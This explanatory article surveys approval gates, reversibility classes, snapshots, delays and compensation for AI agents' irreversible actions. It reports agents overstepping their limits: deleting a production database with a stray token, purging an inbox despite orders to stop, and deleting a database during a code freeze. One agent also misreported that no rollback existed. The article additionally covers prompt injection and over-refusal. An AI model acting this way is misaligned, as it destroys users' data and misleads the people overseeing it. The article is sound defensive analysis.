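# Consent and override mechanisms for irreversible actions by AI agents

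## How AI agents act and where an action can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools may let it run commands on a computer, edit files, change a database, send messages or spend money. Consent and override mechanisms are controls placed between an agent's choice of an action and its effect. Some require a person's permission, some block actions by rule, some have a second model decide instead of a person, and others allow the action but keep a way to undo it. They matter most for irreversible actions. An action is irreversible if the user cannot restore the prior state with the means actually available, so the same deletion can be irreversible for a company without a good backup but not for a company with one.

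Accidents of this kind can happen without an attacker. Often the cause is overreach, where an agent without hostile intent does something beyond what the user asked for or would accept. Two such cases from early 2026, a deleted company database and a purged inbox, show where somebody could have stopped the agent.

### The agent loop

A language model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the program around the model that carries out its tool calls and can hold or block them. According to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the model in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reasons at each step, while the harness executes commands, collects their output, manages permissions and determines when the loop is done.

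Each pass through the loop begins when the harness assembles a text for the model from standing instructions, the user's request and the conversation so far. The model produces either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to take an action such as running a command or deleting a record. The harness checks the call against any rules it has. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back to the model for the next step. To fix one bug, the agent may read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a formatting error and run the tests a third time. OpenAI explains that the turn ends when the model produces an ordinary message and control returns to the user. By then, the main product is often the changes the agent has already made on the user's machine, so a user who reads only the closing message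 learns of each action after it has happened.

Every effect the model has on a file or database passes through the harness, so the harness is the obvious place for a gate, which holds a tool call until an approver (a rule, a person or another model) decides on it. The most familiar gate is the permission prompt, which asks the user to approve or refuse one tool call. An override is someone's explicit decision to allow an action that a rule or reviewer would otherwise stop. A sandbox is an enforced boundary on the files, network and programs that the agent can reach. It limits the damage the agent can do, so the agent can work inside it without asking for approval each time.

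The services that an agent's tools act on, such as a mail provider or a database host, sit outside the harness and can run their own checks. Many now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling outside tools. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* gives a figure of more than 17,000 registered MCP servers. The article draws on a long interview, but ServiceNow is a business-software vendor with a product to sell. A service that runs an MCP server chooses which tools to offer through it, which helps only if the agent has no other way to reach the service.

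### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depended on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, the cloud host that held the database, later published its own. The two accounts give the same sequence of events but differ on some of the blame.

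The agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, the unit of storage that holds a database, though nobody had asked for a deletion. For this it used an API token, a string of characters that identifies a program to a service, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production data.

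A narrower credential would have ended the episode there, because a token confined to staging could not have reached the production volume. Crane's complaint that Railway's tokens had no scopes and that every one was "effectively root" is not quite right. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, lists tokens for a whole account, for one workspace and for one project, and a user can narrow a project token to a single environment. PocketOS's token was of the broadest kind. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest path gave too much access. Crane still has a point, because the three kinds of token differ in which resources they open, not in which operations they allow. Crane wanted limits on operations, so that a token for managing domains could not delete anything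 anywhere.

Once it had the token, the agent ran one shell command that sent a single deletion request to Railway. A gate in the harness could have stopped the deletion at this point if Cursor had held the command and shown it to a person, who could have refused it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop tool calls from altering production environments. None of them stopped this call, but the post does not include the approval settings in force. A gate would also have needed to recognise the danger, because the command was an ordinary web request with the deletion inside its contents. A rule that checked only the program's name would probably have let it through.

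Railway's server received a valid token and carried out the request. Crane says the whole deletion took nine seconds. The service did not prompt for the volume's name, send a message to the owner's phone or warn that the data was live. Crane argues that destructive operations need a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. Railway counters that deployment scripts, which also run unattended, rely on the API doing what an authenticated caller requests. Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict because a confirmation that reliably stops an unattended agent will also stop an unattended script.

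A delay avoids that conflict. Railway already gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay. Within a week of the incident, Railway extended the same 48-hour period to the API (Railway, *Changelog #0288*, 2026). A delay requires no judgement about the caller and leaves scripts working, but somebody must notice the deletion in time. That would have been easy here, since Crane was appealing to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes.

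Backups were the last safeguard, but Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and warned in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The newest copy Crane could access was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails while renters stood at the counters of firms that had no record of them. Customers who had signed up since the copy was made had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment processor kept billing them.

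The recent data still existed. Railway keeps a second set of "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer configures any. Cooper told ABC News that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) dates this to Sunday 26 April. Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway now delays that step too. However, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, so for most of that weekend the deletion was irreversible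 in practice for the user, even though an intact copy existed.

Railway now steers agents towards its MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and picks which projects to expose, and this process leaves no token on disk. The server's fixed list of tools narrows what can go wrong if an agent has no other route, but it doesn't make it impossible for an agent to go rogue, which is what Abdelwahab claims. The PocketOS agent bypassed the protected routes by using a token it had come across, and it could have done the same with the MCP server installed.

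The agent's own explanation of the deletion deserves less weight than it received. When Crane asked for one, the agent generated a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, which newspapers called a confession. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis, and ServiceNow's interviewer likewise concluded that a fluent explanation given afterward may have no causal connection to what happened. Railway's account independently confirms the token and the request, but why the model chose to delete a volume remains unknown.

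### An instruction is not a gate

PocketOS had rules against this. Crane showed ServiceNow's interviewer the project's rules file, which told the agent never to guess and not to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them. The harness passed this file to the model as text, so the rules could influence which tool call the model proposed but could not stop a call once it was proposed.

An incident two months earlier shows the difference more clearly. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that takes instructions through a chat app and was running on a Mac mini at home. Tom's Hardware reports that while the agent was archiving old email from some accounts, Yue asked it to look at another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending the request with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent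 began clearing the inbox anyway. Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) describes, show four messages to the agent between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. Yue first asked what was going on, then sent three messages ordering it to stop, but the agent kept issuing commands. Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that hundreds of emails were lost, though the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them.

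Yue attributed this to compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, *Compaction*, the full history stays on disk, but the model may no longer see older details and pending requests. The workflow had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the instruction to wait was lost. Yue was not certain that this was the whole cause, and said that an earlier effort to delete every "be proactive" instruction from the agent's files might have missed one.

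The exact cause matters less to the design of a safeguard than the fact that, in both cases, only the model's own compliance could stop a proposed deletion from being carried out. Compaction can make an instruction lose its effect, but the PocketOS agent broke rules that, as far as anyone has reported, were still in its context. Even Yue's orders to stop were only more text for the model to process, and the run ended only when the program ended.

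In their security guide, OpenClaw's developers also describe guardrails in the system prompt, the standing instructions to the model, as "soft guidance only" and leave enforcement to tool policies, approvals and sandboxing. According to OpenClaw's documentation, one setting controls whether the harness blocks all shell commands, allows only those on a list, or allows everything. Another controls whether it prompts the user never, only for commands missing from the list, or every time. These settings are stored in the harness's configuration, so summarizing the conversation cannot remove them, and the tool the agent uses to edit its configuration blocks changes to them. If the harness had been set to prompt for every command, the first deletion would have waited for Yue's approval regardless of what the model had forgotten.

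By default, OpenClaw never prompts the user. The guide describes this as "intentional UX" for a machine with one trusted owner. After the incident, Yue's agent promised to show its plan and get approval in future, and wrote this into its memory as a hard rule, but the rule was only another instruction.

The default exists because an agent that must wait for an answer does nothing until the user comes back. OpenClaw's selling point is that it is the "AI that actually does things" and saves its owner time (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a description of agents that open pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase, while their users are away from their desks. Sorting a large inbox takes many commands, most of them harmless searches, and a prompt for each would have returned much of the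 work to Yue. Days after losing the database, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would go on using it every day. Users like these will accept a gate that holds deletions and lets searches and test runs through, but the harness has to tell these commands apart before any of them runs.

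## Deciding which actions cannot be undone

A gate that holds deletions and lets searches through must classify each tool call before it runs. Most systems already have permissions, but these determine only whether the agent may make the call. PocketOS's token permitted the agent to delete a production volume, regardless of whether anyone could restore it. Severity, the amount of harm a mistaken call would do, is also distinct from reversibility. A wrong price on a busy shop's website can cost thousands in an hour, even though it takes seconds to correct. A typo in an email hardly matters, even though nobody can recall the email. The agent's confidence doesn't help much either. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that a search and an irreversible transfer may both have a 20% chance of error, but only the search is easy to retry.

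### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly. A full record of the prior state must exist, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The principal, meaning whoever's authority the recovery relies on, must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. PocketOS's deletion failed the second because only Railway could reach the intact copy. A public post deleted a minute later fails the third if anyone has read it.

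Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to define five classes, R0 to R4, each with a suggested policy. The examples here are tools for Git, which keeps a codebase's version history, and for SQLite, a small database.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since no outside state changes | `git_diff_staged` shows the changes selected for the next version | Act |
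| R1, restorable | The principal can restore the exact prior state | `git_commit` records a new version, which a further command can take back | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | `create_table` adds a table; removing it can leave a small internal record behind | Ask, or act within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unbounded effort | `git_reset` clears the selection of changes, which the user may not be able to rebuild exactly | Ask every time |
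| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | `write_query` changes database records at once, with no later rollback | Never act without explicit authorization |

R3 also covers changes to credentials and access. PocketOS's deletion belongs there too, because recovery depended on Railway.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar four-class scheme but counts a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi instead put any intended delivery to an outsider in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Their classification is safer for a gate, since a correction doesn't take back what the recipient has learned. However, it puts a routine reply to a customer in the same class as destroying a database, so a gate that relies on class alone will require approval for many actions that hardly matter.

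### Labelling real tools

In Waghmare and Sufi's classifier, an unlabelled tool counts as R4. A labelled tool starts in the class of its broadest effect, and rules about a call's arguments can lower the class for narrow uses. The classifier tries the rules in order and applies the first that matches. If an argument is missing or matches no rule, the call normally keeps the tool's starting class.

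A rule of this kind should describe a form that is known to be safe. Checking that a dangerous word is absent, or even that a harmless one is present, is not enough, because a database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, can still call a function that changes data. For the same reason, a tool that runs any shell command would start at R4. The web request that deleted PocketOS's volume would then have waited for a person, even if nobody had anticipated it. But somebody has to write a rule for each kind of harmless command before the agent can run it without a prompt.

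*Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes an interface for supervising agents, uses a model for part of this decision. The developer marks each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user has to approve it, and scrolling a page never is, so it runs at once. A second model judges whether to ask the user, but only for actions marked maybe, such as clicking a button, where the effect depends on the button.

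Waghmare and Sufi also compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. They classified 333 (62%) as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 (21%) as R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are therefore R4. They wrote these draft labels with AI assistance, so the labels don't measure how often the tools do lasting damage in use.

MCP also lets a server label a tool with four hints: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside parties. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes confirmation prompts as the most common use of these hints. A harness might skip the prompt for a read-only tool and show one for a destructive tool. The cautious default is to treat a tool without hints as destructive and as dealing with outside parties. But many servers ship without hints, and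 harnesses vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A bigger weakness is that each server labels its own tools, so a malicious server can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. The developer reference, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, therefore says that harnesses should never base tool-use decisions on hints from untrusted servers. The blog adds that even a trusted hint doesn't restrict what a tool can do, and that guarantees have to come from controls such as sandboxes.

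Hints lose information even when servers set them honestly. Waghmare and Sufi translated them into classes, putting read-only tools in R0, other tools that deal with outsiders in R4, the remaining destructive tools in R3 and everything else in R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because MCP has no hint for compensation. Of the 481 tools with comparable hints, 118 landed in a different class from the one in the registry, 85 of them higher and 33 lower. For a gate that prompts at R2 and above, 61 of those differences change whether it prompts. Using the hints instead of the registry would add prompts for 41 tools and remove them for 20. The registry puts ten of those 20 in R4, but their servers mark them as read-only.

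The registry itself may be wrong in some of these cases. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were higher and six were lower. Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the check was not independent. The AI made at least one mistake, proposing R0 for a browser search tool that can write its output to a file.

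Agreement also varied widely by class. Sufi agreed with 28 of the 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. The sample over-represents the middle classes, and weighting each class by its share of the registry would raise the overall match to about 74%. Still, the labels are least settled for R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Part of the disagreement is over scope. Incidental notifications don't count in the registry, for example, but a stricter reader would treat anyone who received one as an outsider who has seen the change.

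### Harmless calls that become irreversible in sequence

Whether a call can be reversed can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Reading a private file changes nothing, and fetching a web page usually changes nothing either. But a fetch sends a request to somebody else's server, and the request can carry information. If the agent has already read the private file, the same fetch could disclose its contents, and restoring a backup would not undo the disclosure. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, explains that ordinary access control misses this because it decides each request separately, so a series of permitted actions can add up to a leak that nobody authorized.

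An attacker can cause such a sequence by planting instructions in something the agent reads. Model Context Protocol cites a demonstration that used the description of a calendar event. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Users often combine tools from several servers, so no single server can detect whether a session has all three.

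Waghmare and Sufi address this with a session guard. After the session has read any data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could carry data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list. They tested the guard by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks. AgentDojo tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent, and tau-squared-bench has agents handle customer-service requests from simulated users. In the replay, they counted approval points, the calls at which a gate would have required approval. Of the runs, 1,209 were ordinary and 949 had planted instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could identify the action responsible.

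| When the gate asks | Approval points in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held, of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Every action that writes | 1,895 | 18 |
| R2 and above, with the session guard | 1,904 | 29 |
| The same, but web visits count as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 |

The guard held all 29 attack actions, including 11 that the simple write rule did not, all because it treated a web visit as a possible leak. Approval points rose slightly, from 1,895 to 1,904, or about 1.6 per run in both cases, although the researchers had hoped that finer classes would reduce prompts. The two counts were identical in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. This may be because so few writing tools in the registry belong in R1 that asking from R2 upwards is almost the same as asking about every write, though the benchmarks use different tools. A replay also cannot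 show what the agent would have done after a refusal, or whether the user would have refused.

### Searching for a way back

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the state of the system at the time, which a label fixed in advance doesn't capture. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the gate looks for a way to undo each call before the call runs. A human curator first records, for each tool, which other tools reverse its effects and under what conditions. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR reads the current state from the database and works backwards through the proposed calls, looking for a series of further calls that would undo them (an inverse sequence).

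POLAR scores each step in the sequence between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the curator's confidence in the entry. A conditional inverse also scores *w*, but only if its condition holds in the current state. A step that compensates at some loss scores *w* × (1 − loss), and one with an irreversible or external effect scores 0. The whole sequence takes its lowest step score. The version that Kang and colleagues tested refuses any call that scores below 0.80 or has no complete inverse. POLAR doesn't test the sequence, so a high score means only that the curator's records contain a way to undo the call.

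Kang and colleagues ran six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of tau-squared-bench. POLAR raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The clearest gains were in the airline tasks, where four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models did worse in retail, where the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR most often blocked that model's calls to return or exchange delivered goods. A return may be hard to reverse but still be what the customer asked for, and asking the customer could avoid refusing it by mistake. POLAR has a mode that asks the user, but Kang and colleagues withheld the comparative results for that mode because their archived records conflicted.

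It is also unclear whether the search produced the airline gains. The airline records contain no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, it refused nearly every change. That version improved one small model's score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full search. The weaker agents may have done better simply because something stopped them from changing bookings. The full search does, however, give an approver a proposed recovery path to inspect.

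### When a prompt is worth its cost

Even when an action is irreversible, an agent must still decide whether to ask about it, because a prompt interrupts the user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) treats this decision as a problem of expected value. Horvitz's system, LookOut, used the text of an email to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing, depending on that probability and the benefits and harms of each option.

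The same reasoning gives a rule for gates. Let *p* be the chance that the user would refuse the call if they fully understood it, *L* the loss if it is wrong and *r* the share of that loss that the user can recover. Without a prompt, the expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*. A prompt prevents the loss only if the approver notices the problem, which happens with chance *d*. It therefore saves, on average:

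*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Against this stands *c*, the cost of the interruption. Approvers also sometimes refuse good actions. If they do so with chance *f*, and each such refusal costs *B*, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*. The harness should ask if:

*p* × *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

If the approver never errs, the harness should ask whenever the chance of being wrong times the amount at stake exceeds the burden of asking. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026), a paper on voice agents, derives a threshold of this form. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar trade-off to clarifying questions, and its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four test domains.

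Suppose, with invented values, that an agent is about to overwrite a customer table. There is a 2% chance that the user would refuse (*p* = 0.02), the approver notices half of all problems (*d* = 0.5), and a mistake would cost $10,000. A prompt costs $2 for the interruption, plus an average of $0.98 because approvers wrongly refuse 1% of good actions, at $100 each. If the data cannot be recovered (*r* = 0), the prompt saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 × $10,000 = $100 and costs $2.98, so the harness should ask. If the user can recover 99% of the loss (*r* = 0.99), the prompt saves only $1, which is less than it costs. The savings and the cost are equal at about *r* = 0.97.

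Now suppose that the harness can raise *r* from 0 to 0.99 by taking a snapshot, a saved copy of the table, for $0.50.

| What the harness does | Expected loss | Cost of the safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the call | $200.00 | $0.00 | $200.00 |
| Asks first | $100.00 | $2.98 | $102.98 |
| Takes a snapshot first | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.50 |
| Does both | $1.00 | $3.48 | $4.48 |

With these numbers, the snapshot can replace the prompt, and it is far more useful because it also protects against mistakes the approver would have missed. But *r* has to include the chance that the restore fails. PocketOS had backups, but they were in the volume that the agent deleted. If *r* were actually 0.9, adding a prompt to the snapshot would save $10, so the prompt would be worth having again.

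The hardest value to estimate is *p*. In *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, Bhatia and Neuman (2026) argue that nobody can check such an estimate properly, because what a user wanted can't be observed even afterwards, and approval rates partly measure complacency. They would make reversibility the main factor in how sure a system must be before it acts, since it determines whether a mistake can be remedied. A practical reason to agree is that an operator can test *r* by restoring a snapshot. They also warn that too strict a threshold trains users to approve without looking. Under the rule, each unnecessary prompt lowers *d* for later prompts, so *c* should be higher than the few seconds it takes to answer.

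A wrong refusal can also do serious harm. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a holding deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, and the user loses the deposit. A person could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Stopping before the agent paid the deposit would have saved the user that money.

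Reversible work can also justify a confirmation prompt, because redoing it takes time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a model of expected time to place confirmations in the middle of multi-step tasks. In a study with 48 participants, these confirmations cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

Zhang and colleagues extend the trade-off to a choice among several safeguards, including an automatic check, a sandbox and human approval. Their system picks the safeguard with the lowest sum of remaining risk and cost. The action's reversibility limits the options, so an irreversible transfer can't go to a sandbox. With their system, 7.02% of simulated 20-step tasks included a seriously harmful error, compared with 14.75% with a gate that had the same options but ranked actions by uncertainty alone.

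Without the matching to reversibility, the figure was 15.53%, but that comparison overstates the value of the matching because the reduced version could use only automatic checks, so it also lost the sandbox and human approval. The simulation also assumes that human approval prevents 96% of errors, which is optimistic for people who see many prompts.

How often a snapshot can replace an approval prompt depends on what the agent does. A snapshot can't undo a disclosure, because restoring a saved copy doesn't remove the information from whoever received it. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay, saving a copy before eligible file edits removed only one of the 1,904 approval points in ordinary runs, because the benchmarks contained few such edits. Zhai and colleagues argue that a better planner or model cannot make an action easier to undo once the agent has taken it. They propose changing the tools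 by adding ways to compensate for actions, making actions reversible by default and postponing irreversible steps.

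## Making actions reversible with snapshots, delays and compensation

A system can make a deletion reversible by keeping the old data. A snapshot saves a copy before the call runs. Staging keeps the agent's changes separate from the real data until someone commits them, and a soft delete hides a record immediately but erases it only after a waiting period. If nothing can restore the old state, the system can use compensation, which means preparing a second action that offsets the first. A dry run reports what a call would change without changing it, which helps people choose among these methods.

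### A snapshot that worked

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the app-building and hosting platform Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then gave Lemkin wrong information about recovery. In a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit "assured me its built-in rollback did not support database rollbacks" and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin ran the rollback anyway and recovered the data. Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, listed database changes among the things a rollback reverts. Vanlightly calls it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice. A user who believed the agent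 could have lost the data for good even though a working snapshot was readily available. A harness should therefore get the list of recovery options from the service that stores the snapshots and show it directly to the user, without asking the model.

According to the same documentation, a rollback discards everything after the chosen point, including the user's own edits. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced improvements to rollback, along with automatic separation of development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent.

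According to Replit's *Data recovery*, users can now return a development database to any checkpoint the agent created. They can return a production database to a chosen moment in the past 7 days on the Core plan, or 28 days on the Pro and Teams plans. Users restore the database and the app's code separately, so if an agent has renamed a column and edited the code that reads it, the user has to return both to the same moment or the app may break.

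A snapshot is also useless if nobody can restore it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the finished edit of a reality series in October 2026 through human error and a failed backup, correcting early reports that blamed an AI agent.

### How agents damage files

Lemkin's recovery was easier than many. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and the other 83 described weaknesses. Overwriting was the most common kind of damage (44%), followed by deletion (39%) and leaked secrets (17%).

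In reports with a clear outcome, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair, for example with one Git command. People rarely complain publicly about files they recover quickly, so the 40% figure probably overstates how often the damage is permanent.

Zhong and colleagues also sorted the causes by role. One report can have several causes, so the counts overlap.

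| Role | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130), user's instructions not followed (56), planted instructions followed (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrails (147), policies too rigid for the task (130) |
| User | 105 | Automatic approval of everything (80), prompts that hid the real effect (31) |

In 28 reports, compaction had removed the user's instruction from the model's context, as Yue suspected had happened with the purged inbox. The most common guardrail failure, in 77 reports, was a shell loophole. Harnesses can apply rules to their own tools for reading and writing files, but a shell command can do the same things without using those tools.

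Many developers rely on Git to undo such damage, but Git saves only the files a user has told it to track. It misses changes outside the project folder, which occurred in 42% of the harmful cases, and skips files on the project's ignore list, often including secrets and large data files. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. Some filesystems, such as ZFS, can restore a whole disk to an earlier state, but this may throw away unrelated work the user did in the meantime.

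### Staging changes until the user commits them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the real files. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves the original on the disk. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and applies the edit to the copy. Later commands run as if these changes were real, so the agent can keep working. At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them, neither of which the agent can do itself.

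YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can roll back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS rebuilds the earlier state from a journal of every change. It keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also undo a mistaken rollback.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS has a gate that asks the user before a program opens a protected file. The gate refuses access if nobody answers in time.

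To test the design, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. They ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with and without YoloFS. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, for example when an installer overwrote the project's settings with production defaults.

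The changes in those three tasks were only staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easier to spot than among the hundreds of changes a long session can produce.

On 112 simple file tasks, YoloFS reduced Claude Code's average number of interruptions per task from 0.9 to 0.4 without lowering its success rate, which was 99% with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex, using a sandbox that allows changes inside the project, also averaged 0.4 interruptions and completed every task. The count covers only requests that the user had to answer before the agent could continue, so it excludes time spent on the final review.

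### Dry runs and waiting periods

A filesystem can stage changes only to its own files. In some other systems, an agent can see the result of a change only after making it for real. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a live cluster, a group of machines that run a company's services. An agent debugging the cluster must apply a new configuration to find out whether it works, because nobody can make a private copy of the whole cluster for it.

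Some tools for such systems offer a dry run. It can show which data the harness should copy before the real call and give an approver something concrete to review, but it does not make that call reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested the preview mode of one file-editing tool in two trials and found that it left every byte of the file unchanged.

A preview can be out of date by the time the real call runs. If it lists 40 records for deletion and another program then adds a matching record, the call will delete 41. A preview also covers only the effects its developer thought to include, so a preview of the formatter that deleted documentation would probably not have listed those files. YoloFS avoids this problem for files because it records the changes a command actually makes.

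A soft delete appears to carry out the request but keeps the data until a waiting period ends, so it needs no prediction. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way and now covers the route the PocketOS agent used. How much a delay helps depends on how soon people notice the loss. In Zhong and colleagues' reports, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the harm immediately and 10% noticed later. Even a short delay would therefore let users reverse many mistakes, although a company may not miss a deleted tax archive until the end of the year. The agent's credentials must also not allow it to end the waiting period early, or it could delete the data permanently.

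For messages and payments, the delay has to come before the action takes effect. A mail service can hold an outgoing email for ten minutes, and cancelling it during that time restores the earlier state exactly.

### Compensation and the saga pattern

Databases normally group changes into a transaction, which applies either all of them or none. This works badly for long tasks, because the database may have to block other users from the same data until the task ends. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an action that compensates for it.

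Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, explain the idea with an agent that books a trip. The agent books a flight (*T*₁) and a hotel (*T*₂), but then fails to book a car (*T*₃). The paired actions are cancelling the flight (*C*₁) and cancelling the hotel (*C*₂). The saga runs:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ fails, *C*₂, *C*₁

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. Afterwards, the traveller has no bookings, but the result may differ from never having booked. The hotel may keep a fee, and someone else may have missed the last seat on the flight while the agent held it. Unlike a transaction, a saga lets other people see and react to its intermediate steps.

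Somebody has to work out the compensating action for each tool. *SagaLLM* (2025), by Chang and Geng, applies sagas to teams of agents that plan and carry out a task together. As Perera and colleagues describe it, the system uses a language model to write the plan, find the compensating action for each step and work out what information that action needs. A mistake in any of these can leave the recovery incomplete, and an unexpected failure can send the system into an expensive loop of replanning.

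RAC gives most of this work to ordinary code. It logs each tool call, and if one fails, it retries, looks for an alternative tool and finally compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. It takes the compensating actions from the tools' MCP descriptions or from the developer, and asks a model only if neither supplies one. On complex problems, Perera and colleagues found RAC at least 1.5 to 8 times better in both time and model usage than recovery led by a language model. Those figures don't measure safety, though, and one design choice makes the recovery less safe. If RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects. It would therefore treat a payment tool as harmless if it found no compensating action for it, whereas Waghmare and Sufi's classifier would treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible.

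STRATUS, a system of agents that repair cloud services, applies the same idea by returning a service to a safe state when a repair fails, according to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). STRATUS succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents, but this compares whole systems, so it doesn't show how much rollback contributed.

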